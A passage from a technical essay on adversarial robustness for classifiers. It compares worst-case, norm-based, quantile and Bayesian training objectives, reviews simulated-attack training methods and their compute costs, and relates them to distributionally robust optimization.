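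If she becomes certain of something else, she gets a different training problem. If she puts all the probability on "no attack", the losses are 0.1 and 0.8, and she is back to ordinary training. If she puts it all on A, the losses are 0.2 and 1.0. Model 1 has the lower loss in both cases.

Even certainty about B does not quite reproduce the worst-case objective. It gives 2.0 for model 1 and 0.9 for model 2, whereas the worst-case losses are 2.0 and 1.0. To get the second number right, she has to believe that the attacker will use B against model 1 and A against model 2. In general, the average approaches the maximum if nearly all the probability is on attacks that are nearly the worst for the model she is considering. If such attacks have probability $P$ and each causes a loss within $\eta$ of the maximum, then

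$$\mathbb{E}[L] \ge P\,(\max L - \eta),$$

because the remaining losses are at least zero. As $P$ approaches 1 and $\eta$ approaches 0, the average and the maximum meet.

### Norms of the loss

A defender may find the average too lenient and the maximum too strict. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, connect the two with a norm of the loss. They raise each loss to a power $q \ge 1$, average the results, and take the $q$-th root:

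$$\lVert L \rVert_q = \big(\mathbb{E}[L^q]\big)^{1/q}.$$

At $q = 1$ this is the average loss. As $q$ grows, the largest losses make up more and more of the average, and in the limit only the maximum remains. (This norm is separate from the one that defines the perturbation ball, and the defender can combine any $q$ with any ball.)

In the example, $q = 2$ gives 0.90 for model 1 and 0.88 for model 2, so the ranking has already reversed. At $q = 10$ the scores are 1.70 and 0.92, close to the worst-case values.

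The reversal comes early because B has a probability of 0.2. In a perturbation ball, the most damaging attacks may occupy a tiny share of the volume. Suppose attacks on an MNIST image are uniform over an $\ell_\infty$ ball, and the loss is 10 inside a region that covers a tenth of the ball's width along each pixel and 0 outside it. The image has 784 pixels, so the region has a probability of $10^{-784}$. The maximum loss is 10, but the norm is only about 1.6 even at $q = 1000$. Rice and colleagues found a similar gap in an ordinary MNIST network, where they estimated a norm of about 4.5 at $q = 1000$ and PGD found an average loss of 11.6.

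For the same reason, the defender can't estimate the norm for large $q$ by drawing random attacks, because she will almost never draw one that matters. Rice and colleagues instead work through a series of attack distributions. Write $\mu$ for the original distribution and $p_t$ for the distribution proportional to $L^t \mu$, which gives damaging attacks more probability as $t$ increases. Differentiating $\log \mathbb{E}_\mu[L^t]$ with respect to $t$ gives the average of $\log L$ under $p_t$, so

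$$\log \lVert L \rVert_q = \frac{1}{q} \int_0^q \mathbb{E}_{p_t}[\log L]\, dt.$$

The method raises $t$ from 0 to $q$ in small steps, draws an attack from $p_t$ at each step with a sampler that follows the gradient of the loss, and takes the geometric mean of the losses. The sampler needs many steps for every training input, so training large networks this way takes a lot of compute.

A defender who uses the norm still has to specify an attack distribution. An attack she gives probability zero contributes nothing at any $q$. If she ruled out B, the norm for model 1 would approach 0.2 as $q$ grew. The limit is the true worst-case loss if the loss is continuous and the distribution covers the whole ball. She also has no obvious way to choose $q$, since a value such as 10 does not correspond to any stated level of protection.

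### Ignoring a small share of attacks

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, offer a parameter that is easier to interpret. The defender picks a share $\rho$ of attacks to ignore and takes the largest loss among the rest. Formally, her score is the smallest number that the loss exceeds with probability at most $\rho$:

$$Q_\rho(L) = \min\{\,u : \Pr(L > u) \le \rho\,\}.$$

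This is a quantile of the loss, called value at risk in finance. If the defender in the example ignores 20% of attacks, she can ignore B for model 1, which leaves a score of 0.2. For model 2 she can't ignore A, the worst attack, because it has a probability of 0.3, so the score is 1.0 and model 1 is much better by this measure.

This result depends heavily on the exact probabilities. If B had a probability of 0.21, model 1's score would jump from 0.2 to 2.0 and model 2 would win. As long as the defender can ignore B, the loss from B could be 2 or 2,000 without affecting the score. The average loss changes gradually with B's probability and also depends on how much damage B does.

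At $\rho = 0$ the quantile is the largest loss, again excluding attacks of probability zero. It does not generally become the average as $\rho$ rises. At $\rho = 1/2$ it is the median loss, which for Model 1 is 0.1, while the average is 0.51. Robey and colleagues state that the quantile equals the average at $\rho = 1/2$ if the attack distribution is symmetric, but a symmetric attack distribution doesn't guarantee that the median loss equals the mean loss.

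In high dimensions, ignoring 1% of attacks removes most of the protection against a deliberate attacker. Robey and colleagues work out the best linear classifier for two Gaussian classes when the attacks are uniform over an $\ell_2$ ball of radius $\epsilon$. Against the worst attack, the defender should act as if the center of each class had moved a distance $\epsilon$ toward the other. If she ignores a share $\rho$ of attacks, she should assume a smaller shift $v_\rho$, chosen so that a random point in the ball lies at least that far in the harmful direction with probability $\rho$. This shift is small in high dimensions because most random changes to an input are almost at right angles to any given direction. For inputs with 3,072 values, the size of a CIFAR10 image, ignoring 1% of attacks makes $v_\rho$ about 4% of $\epsilon$, so an attacker who chooses his direction can push the input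 more than twenty times as far as the defender assumes.

Robey and colleagues present this result as an advantage because the drop in accuracy shrinks along with $v_\rho$ as the dimension grows. It is an advantage if the changes are random. But an attacker who searches for the worst input, as with PGD, will use attacks from the 1% that the defender ignores.

Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2023), in *It begins with a boundary*, found a different flaw. If the attacks are uniform over a ball, the clean input has probability zero because it is a single point. A classifier can therefore misclassify the clean input without increasing its loss, provided that it gets most of the surrounding points right. They construct a classifier that has zero loss but misclassifies a training point, because a thin spike from the other class's region reaches that point. Robey and colleagues intended the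 method to fall between ordinary and adversarial training, but because of such solutions it doesn't always do so. Bungert and colleagues fix this by counting an error whenever the classifier misclassifies the clean input or more than a share $\rho$ of the altered inputs. In the three-attack example the problem doesn't arise at $\rho = 0.2$, because "no attack" has a probability of 0.5.

The quantile is also hard to minimize, so Robey and colleagues train on an upper bound called conditional value at risk. This is the average loss over the worst share $\rho$ of attacks, and the defender can compute it as

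$$\min_{\alpha}\; \Big\{ \alpha + \frac{1}{\rho}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(L - \alpha,\, 0)\big] \Big\}.$$

Unlike the quantile, the bound runs from the maximum, as $\rho$ approaches 0, to the average at $\rho = 1$. But it can rank models differently from the quantile it replaces. At $\rho = 0.2$, the worst fifth of attacks on model 1 is exactly B, so model 1's bound is 2.0. Model 2's bound is 1.0. These are the worst-case losses, so model 2 ranks first, whereas model 1 ranks first under the quantile at the same $\rho$. Model 1 ranks first under the bound only when the defender averages over about the worst 47% of attacks or more. In this example, a defender who sets $\rho$ to 0.2 in order to ignore B therefore ends up training against B.

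### What "degenerate" means here

The attack distribution in adversarial training is a point mass, which probability theorists call a degenerate distribution. "Degenerate" is a technical term here and doesn't imply a defect.

Any worst-case rule can be written as an average, because the maximum of a set of losses is the average under a point mass at the maximum. Hubin (1980), in *Minimizing Maximin*, similarly points out that maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best, selects the same actions as assuming the worst possible state of the world, given one's choice. He adds that maximax, the rule of choosing the option with the best possible outcome, selects the same actions as assuming the best state. For a defender, maximax would mean training on the least harmful attack for each input. That would be a terrible defense, but it fits the Bayesian model just as well,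 with a point mass at the minimum loss. So a training method's fit with the model is no evidence for or against the method.

The reduction is still useful because it turns a choice of objective into claims about the attacker that a defender can check. The economist John Harsanyi used a similar translation to criticize the philosopher John Rawls, who had argued that people ignorant of their own place in society would choose its rules by maximin. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) objects that such a person has to judge each society "as if he were sure" of being its worst-off member. He compares this to turning down an excellent job in Chicago for a tedious one in New York because the plane to Chicago might crash, which maximin requires no matter how unlikely a crash is.

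To show that the traveler's choice is irrational, Harsanyi needs the fact that crashes are rare as well as the translation, and he accepts that maximin gives reasonable advice where it roughly agrees with maximizing expected utility. The analogy with adversarial training is weaker still, because deciding to board a plane doesn't make it more likely to crash. An attacker who can see the model responds to the defender's choice and may search for the input that does the most damage. Believing that the attacker will use B against model 1 and A against model 2 would be bizarre if the attacks were accidents, but it is coherent if the attacker chooses after seeing the model.

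A defender can make the choice that adversarial training recommends without holding that belief. In the example, model 2 has the lower average loss if she gives B a probability above about 0.40, so she could think the attacker will probably do something else and still choose the same model as the worst-case rule. At her original probability of 0.2, the two rules choose different models. To justify model 2, she would then need either better evidence about the attacker or a reason to want a guarantee that doesn't depend on her forecast.

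## How do Bayesian methods build and train on a distribution of attacks?

To minimize an average loss over attacks, a defender needs to sample attacks with the probabilities she assigns to them. She can't list every possible attack on an image, so she writes a simulator, a program that takes an image and the model's current parameters and returns one randomly altered image. In each training step, she runs the simulator on a batch of images and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images. Adversarial training with PGD uses the same loop. The Bayesian methods differ from it in how they make the attack random, and in whether they keep a single set of parameters or a distribution over parameters.

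### Sampling damaging inputs

PGD climbs the loss in search of its highest point. In the method that Gallego and colleagues propose for neural networks, the simulated attacker climbs too, but with random noise added at every step:

$$x^{t+1} = x^t + \epsilon\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y) + \xi^t, \qquad \xi^t \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, 2\epsilon I).$$

This is Langevin sampling, a standard way to draw from a distribution using the gradient of its log density. With small steps and a long enough run, its samples $x'$ have density proportional to $e^{L}$, which equals $1/p(y \mid x', \theta)$. If the classifier gives the correct label probability 0.1 at one input and 0.9 at another, the first input is nine times as likely to be sampled.

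Ding, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *How to beat a Bayesian adversary*, add a number $\gamma$ that controls how strongly the attacker prefers damaging inputs:

$$\pi_\gamma(x' \mid x, \theta) \propto e^{\gamma L(\theta, x', y)} \quad \text{for } x' \text{ in the perturbation ball.}$$

At $\gamma = 0$ the attacks are uniform over the ball. As $\gamma$ grows, they concentrate on the inputs with the largest loss, and in the limit the average loss becomes the worst-case loss. The density that Gallego and colleagues use corresponds to $\gamma = 1$, but without restricting attacks to the ball.

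The three-attack example shows how such an attacker responds to the model. The defender originally assigned probabilities of 0.5 to no attack, 0.3 to A and 0.2 to B. Multiplying each by $e^L$ and rescaling raises B's probability to 0.62 against model 1, which handles B badly, but leaves it at 0.20 against model 2. The average loss is now 1.29 for model 1 and 0.89 for model 2, so the ranking reverses.

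For an image, $\gamma = 1$ can favor high-loss attacks only very weakly. In the earlier MNIST example, the loss was 10 in a region that filled $10^{-784}$ of the ball and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying the density there by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, still leaves the region with almost no probability. Attacks from it would be more likely than not only if $\gamma$ were above 180. In such a case, a sampler that reached the stated distribution at $\gamma = 1$ would return almost nothing but random noise. A short run from the clean image gives something closer to a noisy PGD attack, so the attacks depend more on the size and number of steps than on the density formula.

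Gallego and colleagues draw the number of steps at random from a Poisson distribution and the step size from a gamma or rescaled beta distribution. They prefer the rescaled beta, which rules out step sizes too large or too small to be useful. They also suggest choosing randomly between FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack, another gradient-based method, but leave this out of their experiments.

The update also has a version that follows only the sign of the gradient, as FGSM does. Ten steps of size 0.01 in a constant direction move a pixel by 0.1, while the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of about 0.45, nearly half the range from black to white. A person would mostly see the noise, but it would affect the classifier less than the gradient steps would. In a linear model with 784 weights of magnitude $m$, the gradient steps add up to $78m$, while the noise mostly cancels and contributes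 about $13m$.

### An attacker who does not know the model

An attacker who lacks the exact parameters has to attack a guess. Gallego and colleagues represent his possible guesses with $K$ copies of the network, $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_K$, each a plausible setting of the parameters given the data. (They also consider an attacker who doesn't know the architecture, so that a random draw decides whether he attacks a logistic regression or a neural network.) The defender gets the copies by adding noise to ordinary gradient training, which is Langevin sampling again, this time over parameters. The whole procedure is:

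1. For each copy $\theta_i$, draw a step size and a number of steps, and run the noisy climb from the clean images to get attacked images $x'_i$.
2. Compute the training loss of copy $i$ on the clean and attacked images.
3. Move $\theta_i$ a step of size $\eta$ down the gradient of that loss, and add Gaussian noise with variance $2\eta$.
4. Repeat for each new batch. After training, classify an incoming image by averaging the probabilities that the $K$ copies give to each label.

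*Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (Gallego Alcalá, 2021) gives a simpler version that uses equal numbers of clean and attacked images and has only the log-likelihood and log prior in its objective. For spam, where the attacker changes whole words and there is no gradient to follow, he uses only the uncertainty about the model, with five parameter samples at prediction time. An implementer has to multiply each batch's loss by the number of batches in the training set, or the data will count for too little against the prior and the noise.

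The 2020 algorithm trains copy $i$ on the attack computed against copy $i$, so each copy faces an attacker who knows its parameters exactly. To train against an attacker who lacks this knowledge, the defender should train each copy on an attack computed against a different copy. The copies also represent both the defender's uncertainty about which parameters are right and the attacker's uncertainty about which parameters the defender uses. These uncertainties can differ widely. An attacker who has stolen the trained copies knows exactly which parameters the defender uses, even if the defender is unsure that they are right.

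### Making clean and attacked images look alike

The loss in step 2 has four terms in the 2020 version. With $g_\theta(x)$ again standing for the logits, the defender minimizes

$$L(\theta, x, y) + L(\theta, x', y) + \big| g_\theta(x) - g_\theta(x') \big| + \big| \log p(x \mid \theta) - \log p(x' \mid \theta) \big|.$$

(Gallego and colleagues write the negative of this as a quantity to maximize, but their update goes downhill, so an implementer should use the form given here.)

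The third term is a form of adversarial logit pairing. For the fourth, the defender has to get a density for images out of a classifier. She treats the exponential of each logit as an unnormalized joint probability of image and label, and sums over the labels:

$$p(x \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{Z(\theta)} \sum_y e^{g_\theta(x)[y]}.$$

The normalizing constant $Z(\theta)$ is practically impossible to compute, but it cancels in the difference of two log densities.

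The realistic model motivates the fourth term. In that model, a defender who receives $x'$ should average her prediction over the originals it could have come from. This requires $p(x \mid x')$, which equals $p(x' \mid x)\, p(x)/p(x')$ by Bayes' rule. If her model gives clean and attacked images the same density, $p(x \mid x')$ equals $p(x' \mid x)$, which she can simulate. If it also gives them the same label probabilities, she can skip the averaging and classify $x'$ directly.

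The fourth term adds less than this argument implies. The difference in log density cannot exceed the largest difference between corresponding logits, so the fourth term is zero whenever the third is. The loss also doesn't fit $p(x \mid \theta)$ to real images, so this density is computed from the classifier's own scores and is little evidence of how common such images are. Gallego and colleagues report that the average log densities of clean and PGD-attacked images differed by 2.204 in an undefended network, 1.763 after adversarial training and 0.070 after their own training. Because their loss penalizes almost exactly this difference, the drop to 0.070 mainly confirms that the penalty worked.

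In *Protecting Classifiers from Attacks*, the journal version of this work, Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2024) still infer the original input from the received one for small problems and simulate attacks during training for large ones.

### Variational training

Arce and colleagues use variational inference to keep a distribution over parameters. They give every weight its own Gaussian, with an adjustable mean and standard deviation, and tune these numbers, written $\psi$, until the combined distribution $q_\psi(\theta)$ approximates the posterior. With their training-time model, the quantity to minimize is

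$$J(\psi) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim q_\psi}\Big[ -\sum_{i=1}^N \log \mathbb{E}_{x'_i \mid x_i, \theta}\big[ p(y_i \mid x'_i, \theta) \big] \Big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\psi \,\Vert\, p\big),$$

where the Kullback-Leibler term measures how far $q_\psi$ has moved from the prior. By Jensen's inequality, moving the logarithm inside the average over attacks gives an upper bound:

$$\tilde{J}(\psi) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim q_\psi}\Big[ \sum_{i=1}^N \mathbb{E}_{x'_i \mid x_i, \theta}\big[ L(\theta, x'_i, y_i) \big] \Big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\psi \,\Vert\, p\big).$$

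The defender can get an unbiased estimate of this bound from a single draw. In each step she draws standard Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ and sets $\theta = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$ for each weight. She then simulates an attack on each image in the batch, computes the loss, scales it to the size of the training set, adds the KL term and adjusts $\mu$ and $\sigma$. Because all the randomness comes from $\varepsilon$ and the attack's own noise, she can differentiate the result with respect to $\mu$ and $\sigma$.

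Arce and colleagues also describe a way to train on $J$ itself. The defender draws $K$ attacks per image and weights the gradient of each by $e^{-L_k}/\sum_j e^{-L_j}$. The estimate is biased for any finite $K$, but the bias shrinks as $K$ grows. With $K = 1$ the only weight is 1, so a defender who simulates one attack per image trains on the average loss $\tilde{J}$, even if she intended to train on $J$.

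### Noisy steps, mixtures and learned generators

Most of the simulators that Arce and colleagues test take one gradient step and add Gaussian noise:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\, \frac{\nabla_x L}{\lVert \nabla_x L \rVert_2} + \eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

This step has a fixed $\ell_2$ length, so unlike FGSM, it changes some pixels more than others. The noise can take the result outside the $\ell_2$ ball of radius $\epsilon$. In one variant, half the batch gets only the noise. Another variant adds the noise after many PGD steps, which produces stronger attacks but takes more computation.

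With probability 0.4, the mixture used by Arce and colleagues, MIX, only adds Gaussian noise to an image. Otherwise it takes one step of fixed size $\epsilon = 1$ on one of three losses, each with probability 0.2. These are the ordinary training loss; the Carlini-Wagner loss, which compares the correct label's score with the best score among the other labels; and an entropy loss, which rewards the attacker for making the classifier unsure. The paper's main text describes a more diverse attacker, with several attack types and varied parameters. Arce and colleagues explain in the appendix that they used one-step attacks "for computational ease".

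The last simulator is a second neural network, the generator. For MNIST, it takes the image and its label and returns a mean change and a standard deviation for every pixel. At each batch, the defender first adjusts the generator to raise the classifier's loss, then draws attacks from it and trains the classifier on them. Arce and colleagues emphasize that she doesn't have to specify an attack strategy, but she still specifies the attacker's goal, which is to maximize her loss. That objective doesn't reward keeping the distribution wide. A flexible enough generator would maximize the loss by shrinking its standard deviations and always returning the most damaging change it could find, so this simulator is closer to a learned worst-case search than to a forecast of attacks.

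### When the attack depends on the parameters

If the simulator uses the classifier's gradients, a change in $\theta$ affects the loss twice, by changing the classifier's response to a given attack and by changing the attack. Writing the simulated attack as $x' = h(x, \theta, \eta)$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d}{d\theta} L(\theta, x', y) = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} + \Big(\frac{\partial h}{\partial \theta}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla_{x'} L.$$

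The second term is the gradient through the attack. It vanishes at an exact maximizer, as Danskin's theorem implies. If the maximizer is inside the ball, $\nabla_{x'} L$ is zero. If it is on the boundary, it can only move along the boundary, where the loss is flat to first order. The term also vanishes for FGSM, because a tiny change in $\theta$ doesn't change the attack's output unless it flips the sign of some pixel's gradient.

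The fixed-length step, by contrast, changes direction as $\theta$ changes, and this change is perpendicular to the gradient at $x$. If the loss is nearly linear between $x$ and $x'$, the gradient at $x'$ points in nearly the same direction as the gradient at $x$, so the term is close to zero. If the loss curves, the defender has to differentiate through a gradient, which takes more time and memory. She can avoid this with the learned generator because its weights are separate from $\theta$ and she holds them fixed during the classifier's step.

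For attacks drawn from $\pi_\gamma$, Ding and colleagues derive the full gradient of the average loss:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\gamma}[L] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\gamma}[\nabla_\theta L] + \gamma\, \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\gamma}\big(L, \nabla_\theta L\big).$$

The covariance term gives extra weight to attacks with above-average losses. For model 1 in the example, with $\gamma = 1$, it raises the weight on attack B from 0.62 to 1.06 and makes the other two weights slightly negative. The defender would therefore benefit from a slightly higher loss on the two harmless options, because the attacker would then choose B less often. This odd incentive comes from assuming that the attacker chooses each attack with probability proportional to $e^L$.

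The exact Bayesian objective does not have this problem at $\gamma = 1$. The density of an attack is proportional to $e^{L}$ and the likelihood is $e^{-L}$, so the two cancel in the average likelihood, which leaves

$$-\log r_\theta(y \mid x) = \log \mathbb{E}_{u}\big[e^{L(\theta, u, y)}\big],$$

where $u$ is uniform over the ball. The gradient of the right-hand side is exactly $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_1}[\nabla_\theta L]$. A defender who draws attacks from this distribution, treats them as fixed and takes an ordinary training step is therefore following the exact Bayesian objective. She needs the covariance term only if she wants the average loss. The two can still disagree: in the example, the exact scores are 0.87 for model 1 and 0.88 for model 2, so model 1 stays narrowly ahead even though its average loss is much higher.

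To estimate the covariance, Ding and colleagues keep 128 simulated attacks for a single image and update each ten times per training step. A version that uses less computation simulates one attack for each of 128 images and takes the covariance across the whole batch, so it also gives extra weight to images that are hard to classify without any attack. They found that their method was weaker overall than standard training with FGSM.

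### A sampler without a joint distribution

Ye and Zhu (2018), in *Bayesian Adversarial Learning*, wanted to protect against attackers who go beyond the limits that a defender sets in advance. They replaced the hard edge of the ball with a cost $c(\tilde{D}, D)$ for changing the clean dataset $D$ into an attacked one $\tilde{D}$. The blogger seunghan96's summary, *Bayesian Adversarial Learning (NeurIPS 2018)*, gives the cost as the squared distance between original and altered inputs. The method alternates between two random draws:

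$$\tilde{D} \sim p(\tilde{D} \mid \theta, D) \propto e^{L(\tilde{D};\, \theta) - \alpha c(\tilde{D}, D)}, \qquad \theta \sim p(\theta \mid \tilde{D}) \propto e^{-L(\tilde{D};\, \theta)}\, p(\theta).$$

The attacker favors datasets on which the current classifier does badly, unless they cost too much, and the defender favors parameters that do well on the current dataset.

This has the form of Gibbs sampling, which draws from a joint distribution of two unknowns by repeatedly drawing each one given the other. Gibbs sampling works if both conditional distributions come from the same joint distribution, but Arce and colleagues prove that these two don't.

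Suppose that a joint distribution of $\theta$ and $\tilde{D}$ did produce both. To match the defender's draw, it must have the form

$$e^{-L(\tilde{D};\, \theta)}\, p(\theta)\, g(\tilde{D}, D)$$

for some function $g$ that does not involve $\theta$. If $\theta$ is held fixed, the same joint distribution makes the attacker's draw proportional to $e^{-L(\tilde{D};\,\theta)}\, g(\tilde{D}, D)$. But the attacker's draw is proportional to $e^{L(\tilde{D};\,\theta) - \alpha c(\tilde{D}, D)}$, so

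$$g(\tilde{D}, D) \propto e^{2L(\tilde{D};\, \theta) - \alpha c(\tilde{D}, D)}.$$

The right-hand side depends on $\theta$ through the loss, which contradicts the definition of $g$. The one exception is a loss that is the sum of a part that depends only on $\theta$ and a part that depends only on $\tilde{D}$, because the constant of proportionality may depend on $\theta$ and can absorb the first part. Each attack would then do the same damage to every classifier, up to a constant that depends on the classifier, which is not true of real networks.

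The two rules conflict even in a small example with two parameter settings and two attacked datasets, all equally plausible and equally costly, where each setting has loss 0 on one dataset and 1 on the other. The defender's rule makes low-loss pairs of setting and dataset $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely as high-loss pairs, and the attacker's rule does the reverse, so no single table of probabilities can satisfy both. The sampler still settles into a stable pattern, but low-loss pairs make up 73% of those recorded after the defender's draws and 27% of those recorded after the attacker's.

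NeurIPS's published reviews of *Bayesian Adversarial Learning* (2018) show that a reviewer raised the issue before publication, asking for an analysis of the joint posterior and a definition of $p(\tilde{D} \mid D)$, the distribution of attacked data with $\theta$ averaged out. Another reviewer complained that the results could not be reproduced because several of the algorithm's settings were missing.

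Arce and colleagues acknowledge that the proof does not affect the algorithm's practical usefulness. Training against randomly drawn, damaging inputs may protect a classifier whether or not the draws come from a posterior. However, the sampled parameters cannot be interpreted as the defender's beliefs given her data.

A modified sampler would avoid the contradiction. If the defender takes only a small noisy step in $\theta$ before drawing fresh attacks, the calculation for $\gamma = 1$ applies, with a density proportional to $e^{-\alpha c}$ in place of the uniform one. On average, her steps then follow the gradient of the log of a single distribution, in which the prior is multiplied by $1/\mathbb{E}[e^L]$ for each training example. This is a generalized posterior, because the attacks depend on the labels. The algorithm of Gallego and colleagues alternates the same two kinds of draw, so it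 also needs small parameter steps and enough time for the attacks to adapt after each one.

### Uncertainty about the weights

A defender can be unsure about the network's weights without being unsure about the attacker. Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *ADV-BNN*, train a Gaussian distribution over weights, much as Arce and colleagues do, but against the worst input in the ball:

$$\min_\psi \; \sum_{i=1}^N \max_{x' \in \mathcal{B}_\epsilon(x_i)} \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim q_\psi}\big[L(\theta, x', y_i)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\psi \,\Vert\, p\big).$$

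The attacker maximizes the loss averaged over the weights, so he must choose one input to use against all the networks the defender might draw. To find it, the defender runs PGD with a fresh draw of the weights at every step. She then holds the attacked image fixed and updates the means and standard deviations of the weights. Liu and colleagues multiply the KL term by a factor between 0 and 1 when it would be too strong, which moves the result away from a strict Bayesian posterior.

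Random weights can make the attacker's problem harder. Suppose one network has loss 2 under attack A and 0 under attack B, and another has the reverse. An attacker who doesn't know which network he faces causes an average loss of 1 with either attack, while one who can pick a new input for each network causes 2. Sabanayagam and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression*, assume an attacker who can pick a new input for each network in their robust posterior. They note that there are other natural ways to make a posterior robust. A defender can insert the maximum before or after normalizing the likelihood, and before or after normalizing the posterior, and the resulting posteriors agree only when the ball has radius zero.

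Uncertainty about weights is not enough to protect a network in practice, though some researchers hoped it would be. Rios Insua and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Gal and Smith that certain idealized Bayesian networks have no adversarial examples, and suggest combining such networks with a model of the attacker. But practical networks only approximate the posterior, and attacks on them succeed. Arce and colleagues cite *Attacking Bayes*, a 2024 study by Feng and three coauthors. Its attack, PGD+, combines ordinary PGD steps with steps aimed at the network's uncertainty. In Arce and colleagues' own tests on MNIST, an undefended Bayesian network that had never seen an attack in training fell from 96% accuracy to 6% under 50 steps of ordinary PGD.

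### What the training costs

Most of the added computation comes from the attacks. Ordinary training computes the gradient of the loss once per image, a one-step attack adds a second gradient, and PGD with $T$ steps adds $T$. Drawing Gaussian noise takes almost no computation by comparison.

Measurements by Arce and colleagues fit this count. On one A100 graphics processor, a batch of MNIST images took 2.48 milliseconds in ordinary Bayesian training and 4.69 with MIX. The ordinary training includes no attacks, so most of the difference is the time taken by a one-step attack, which a defender using FGSM would also need. On three small regression datasets, robust training was slightly faster than ordinary training, at 0.70 against 0.75 milliseconds on wine data. Arce and colleagues suspect that they had optimized the ordinary code less, so those figures don't measure the overhead.

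The amount of computation grows quickly when the defender keeps several networks or many attacks per image. With $K$ copies of the network, the method of Gallego and colleagues repeats the whole attack and training step $K$ times, and each later prediction takes $K$ evaluations. Ding and colleagues use 128 attacks per image and update each one ten times, which adds 1,280 attack gradients.

Training-time defenses still require little computation compared with inferring the original image from the received one. When Arce and colleagues made this inference with five parameter samples and 100 training images, a single MNIST prediction took 2,470 milliseconds, versus 1.6 milliseconds for an ordinary Bayesian network.

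### Beliefs about an attacker, or noise

Adversarial risk analysis derives the attack distribution from what the defender believes about the attacker's goals and knowledge, but only some of these simulators do that.

| Simulator | What the attacker tries to do | What the defender is unsure about |
|---|---|---|
| Gallego and colleagues, malware | Pass malicious software off as harmless | How much he values success, and how he thinks the classifier will respond |
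| Gallego and colleagues, images | Raise the defender's loss | His copy of the model, his step size and number of steps |
| Ye and Zhu | Raise the loss without changing the input much | Which damaging input he will send |
| Arce and colleagues, mixture | Raise one of three losses, or nothing | Which of the four he will do |
| Arce and colleagues, generator | Raise the defender's loss | Random variation around a learned attack |
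| Liu and colleagues | Raise the average loss over weights | Nothing |

The malware simulator follows adversarial risk analysis closely. The defender draws the attacker's utilities, and the attacker's estimates of the classifier's response, from beta distributions. Gallego and colleagues let the simulated attacker alter one of 76 features in a malicious program, while harmless programs stay unchanged. On attacked data, an undefended classifier was 52% accurate. A defender who ignored the attacker's goals, and treated every possible original within one feature change of the observed program as equally likely, did no better. One who modeled those goals scored 66%. But the beta distributions were centered on the simulated attacker's true values, so the defender's beliefs were unusually accurate.

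The image simulator has no utilities. Its attacker gains from any increase in the loss, on any image, and the Gaussian noise does not correspond to anything he wants. The random copies of the model do represent a belief of the defender's, that the attacker may not know the parameters. A random step size and number of steps also represent her beliefs if she bases their distributions on what she knows about his resources. The probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2 in MIX could be a forecast, and the entropy loss represents a distinct goal, but Arce and colleagues do not derive the numbers from evidence about attackers. They also fix the step size at 1, so their defender is certain about the strength of the attack.

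Gallego Alcalá remarks that a defender could use the full method of adversarial risk analysis in the training-time defense as well. For a differentiable classifier, this takes a small change to the Langevin sampler. For each simulated attack, she draws the value $u_c$ that the attacker places on getting the answer $c$, and lets him climb his own expected utility:

$$x^{t+1} = x^t + \epsilon\, \nabla_x \sum_c u_c\, p(c \mid x^t, \theta) + \xi^t.$$

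An attacker who wants a system to read stop signs as speed limits would have a high $u_c$ for speed limits and would leave most other images alone. Each step still needs one gradient, so the simulation takes no more computation than before. The defender has to supply the distribution of $u_c$, so she needs to know something about who might attack her and why.

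## How is averaging over attacks related to distributionally robust optimization?

A defender who cannot settle on one attack distribution can choose a set of distributions she considers possible, called the ambiguity set, and train against whichever is worst for her model. This is distributionally robust optimization. It reduces to minimizing the average loss under her forecast when the set contains only that forecast, and to adversarial training when the set contains every distribution on the perturbation ball.

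### The worst distribution on the ball

Write $\mathcal{Q}$ for the ambiguity set. For one training input, the defender solves

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim q}\big[L(\theta, x', y)\big].$$

With many inputs, the attacker picks a separate $q$ for each, and she minimizes the average of the results.

Suppose $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every distribution on the ball around $x$. Hold $\theta$ fixed, and let $x^*(\theta)$ be an input in the ball with the largest loss. An average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so no $q$ gives an expected loss above $L(\theta, x^*(\theta), y)$. The point mass at $x^*(\theta)$ is in $\mathcal{Q}$ and gives exactly that loss. The worst expected loss therefore equals the worst-case loss, and the problem is the min-max problem of adversarial training. *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (Dong, Deng and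 colleagues, 2020) uses this argument to show that an attacker free to choose a distribution will choose a single input. If several inputs tie for the largest loss, any mixture of them gives the same expected loss.

In the Bayesian derivation, the defender assumed that the attacker's distribution was a point mass. Here she lets him choose any distribution, and it follows that a point mass is optimal for him. He sees the model before he attacks, so his best single input always does at least as well as randomizing.

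She also needs far fewer beliefs about the attacker than the Bayesian defender with a point mass did, because she only has to believe that the altered input stays in the ball. A spammer who leaves legitimate mail alone, or an attacker with a poor copy of the model, still draws from some distribution in the set, so the average loss he causes is no higher than the worst-case loss she trained on.

### Limiting the largest movement

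Work on distributional robustness usually puts the ambiguity set around the whole data distribution $P$ rather than around each input. The attacker turns $P$ into another distribution $Q$, and a Wasserstein distance measures how far he has to move the inputs to do so. A transport plan $\pi$ pairs original inputs $x$ with altered inputs $x'$ so that the originals follow $P$ and the altered ones follow $Q$. For a number $p \ge 1$,

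$$W_p(P, Q) = \min_{\pi} \big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\lVert x - x' \rVert^p]\big)^{1/p}.$$

As $p$ grows, the largest movements dominate the average, and in the limit $W_\infty(P,Q)$ is the largest distance that any input has to move under the best plan. To stop the attacker from changing labels, the defender treats examples with different labels as infinitely far apart.

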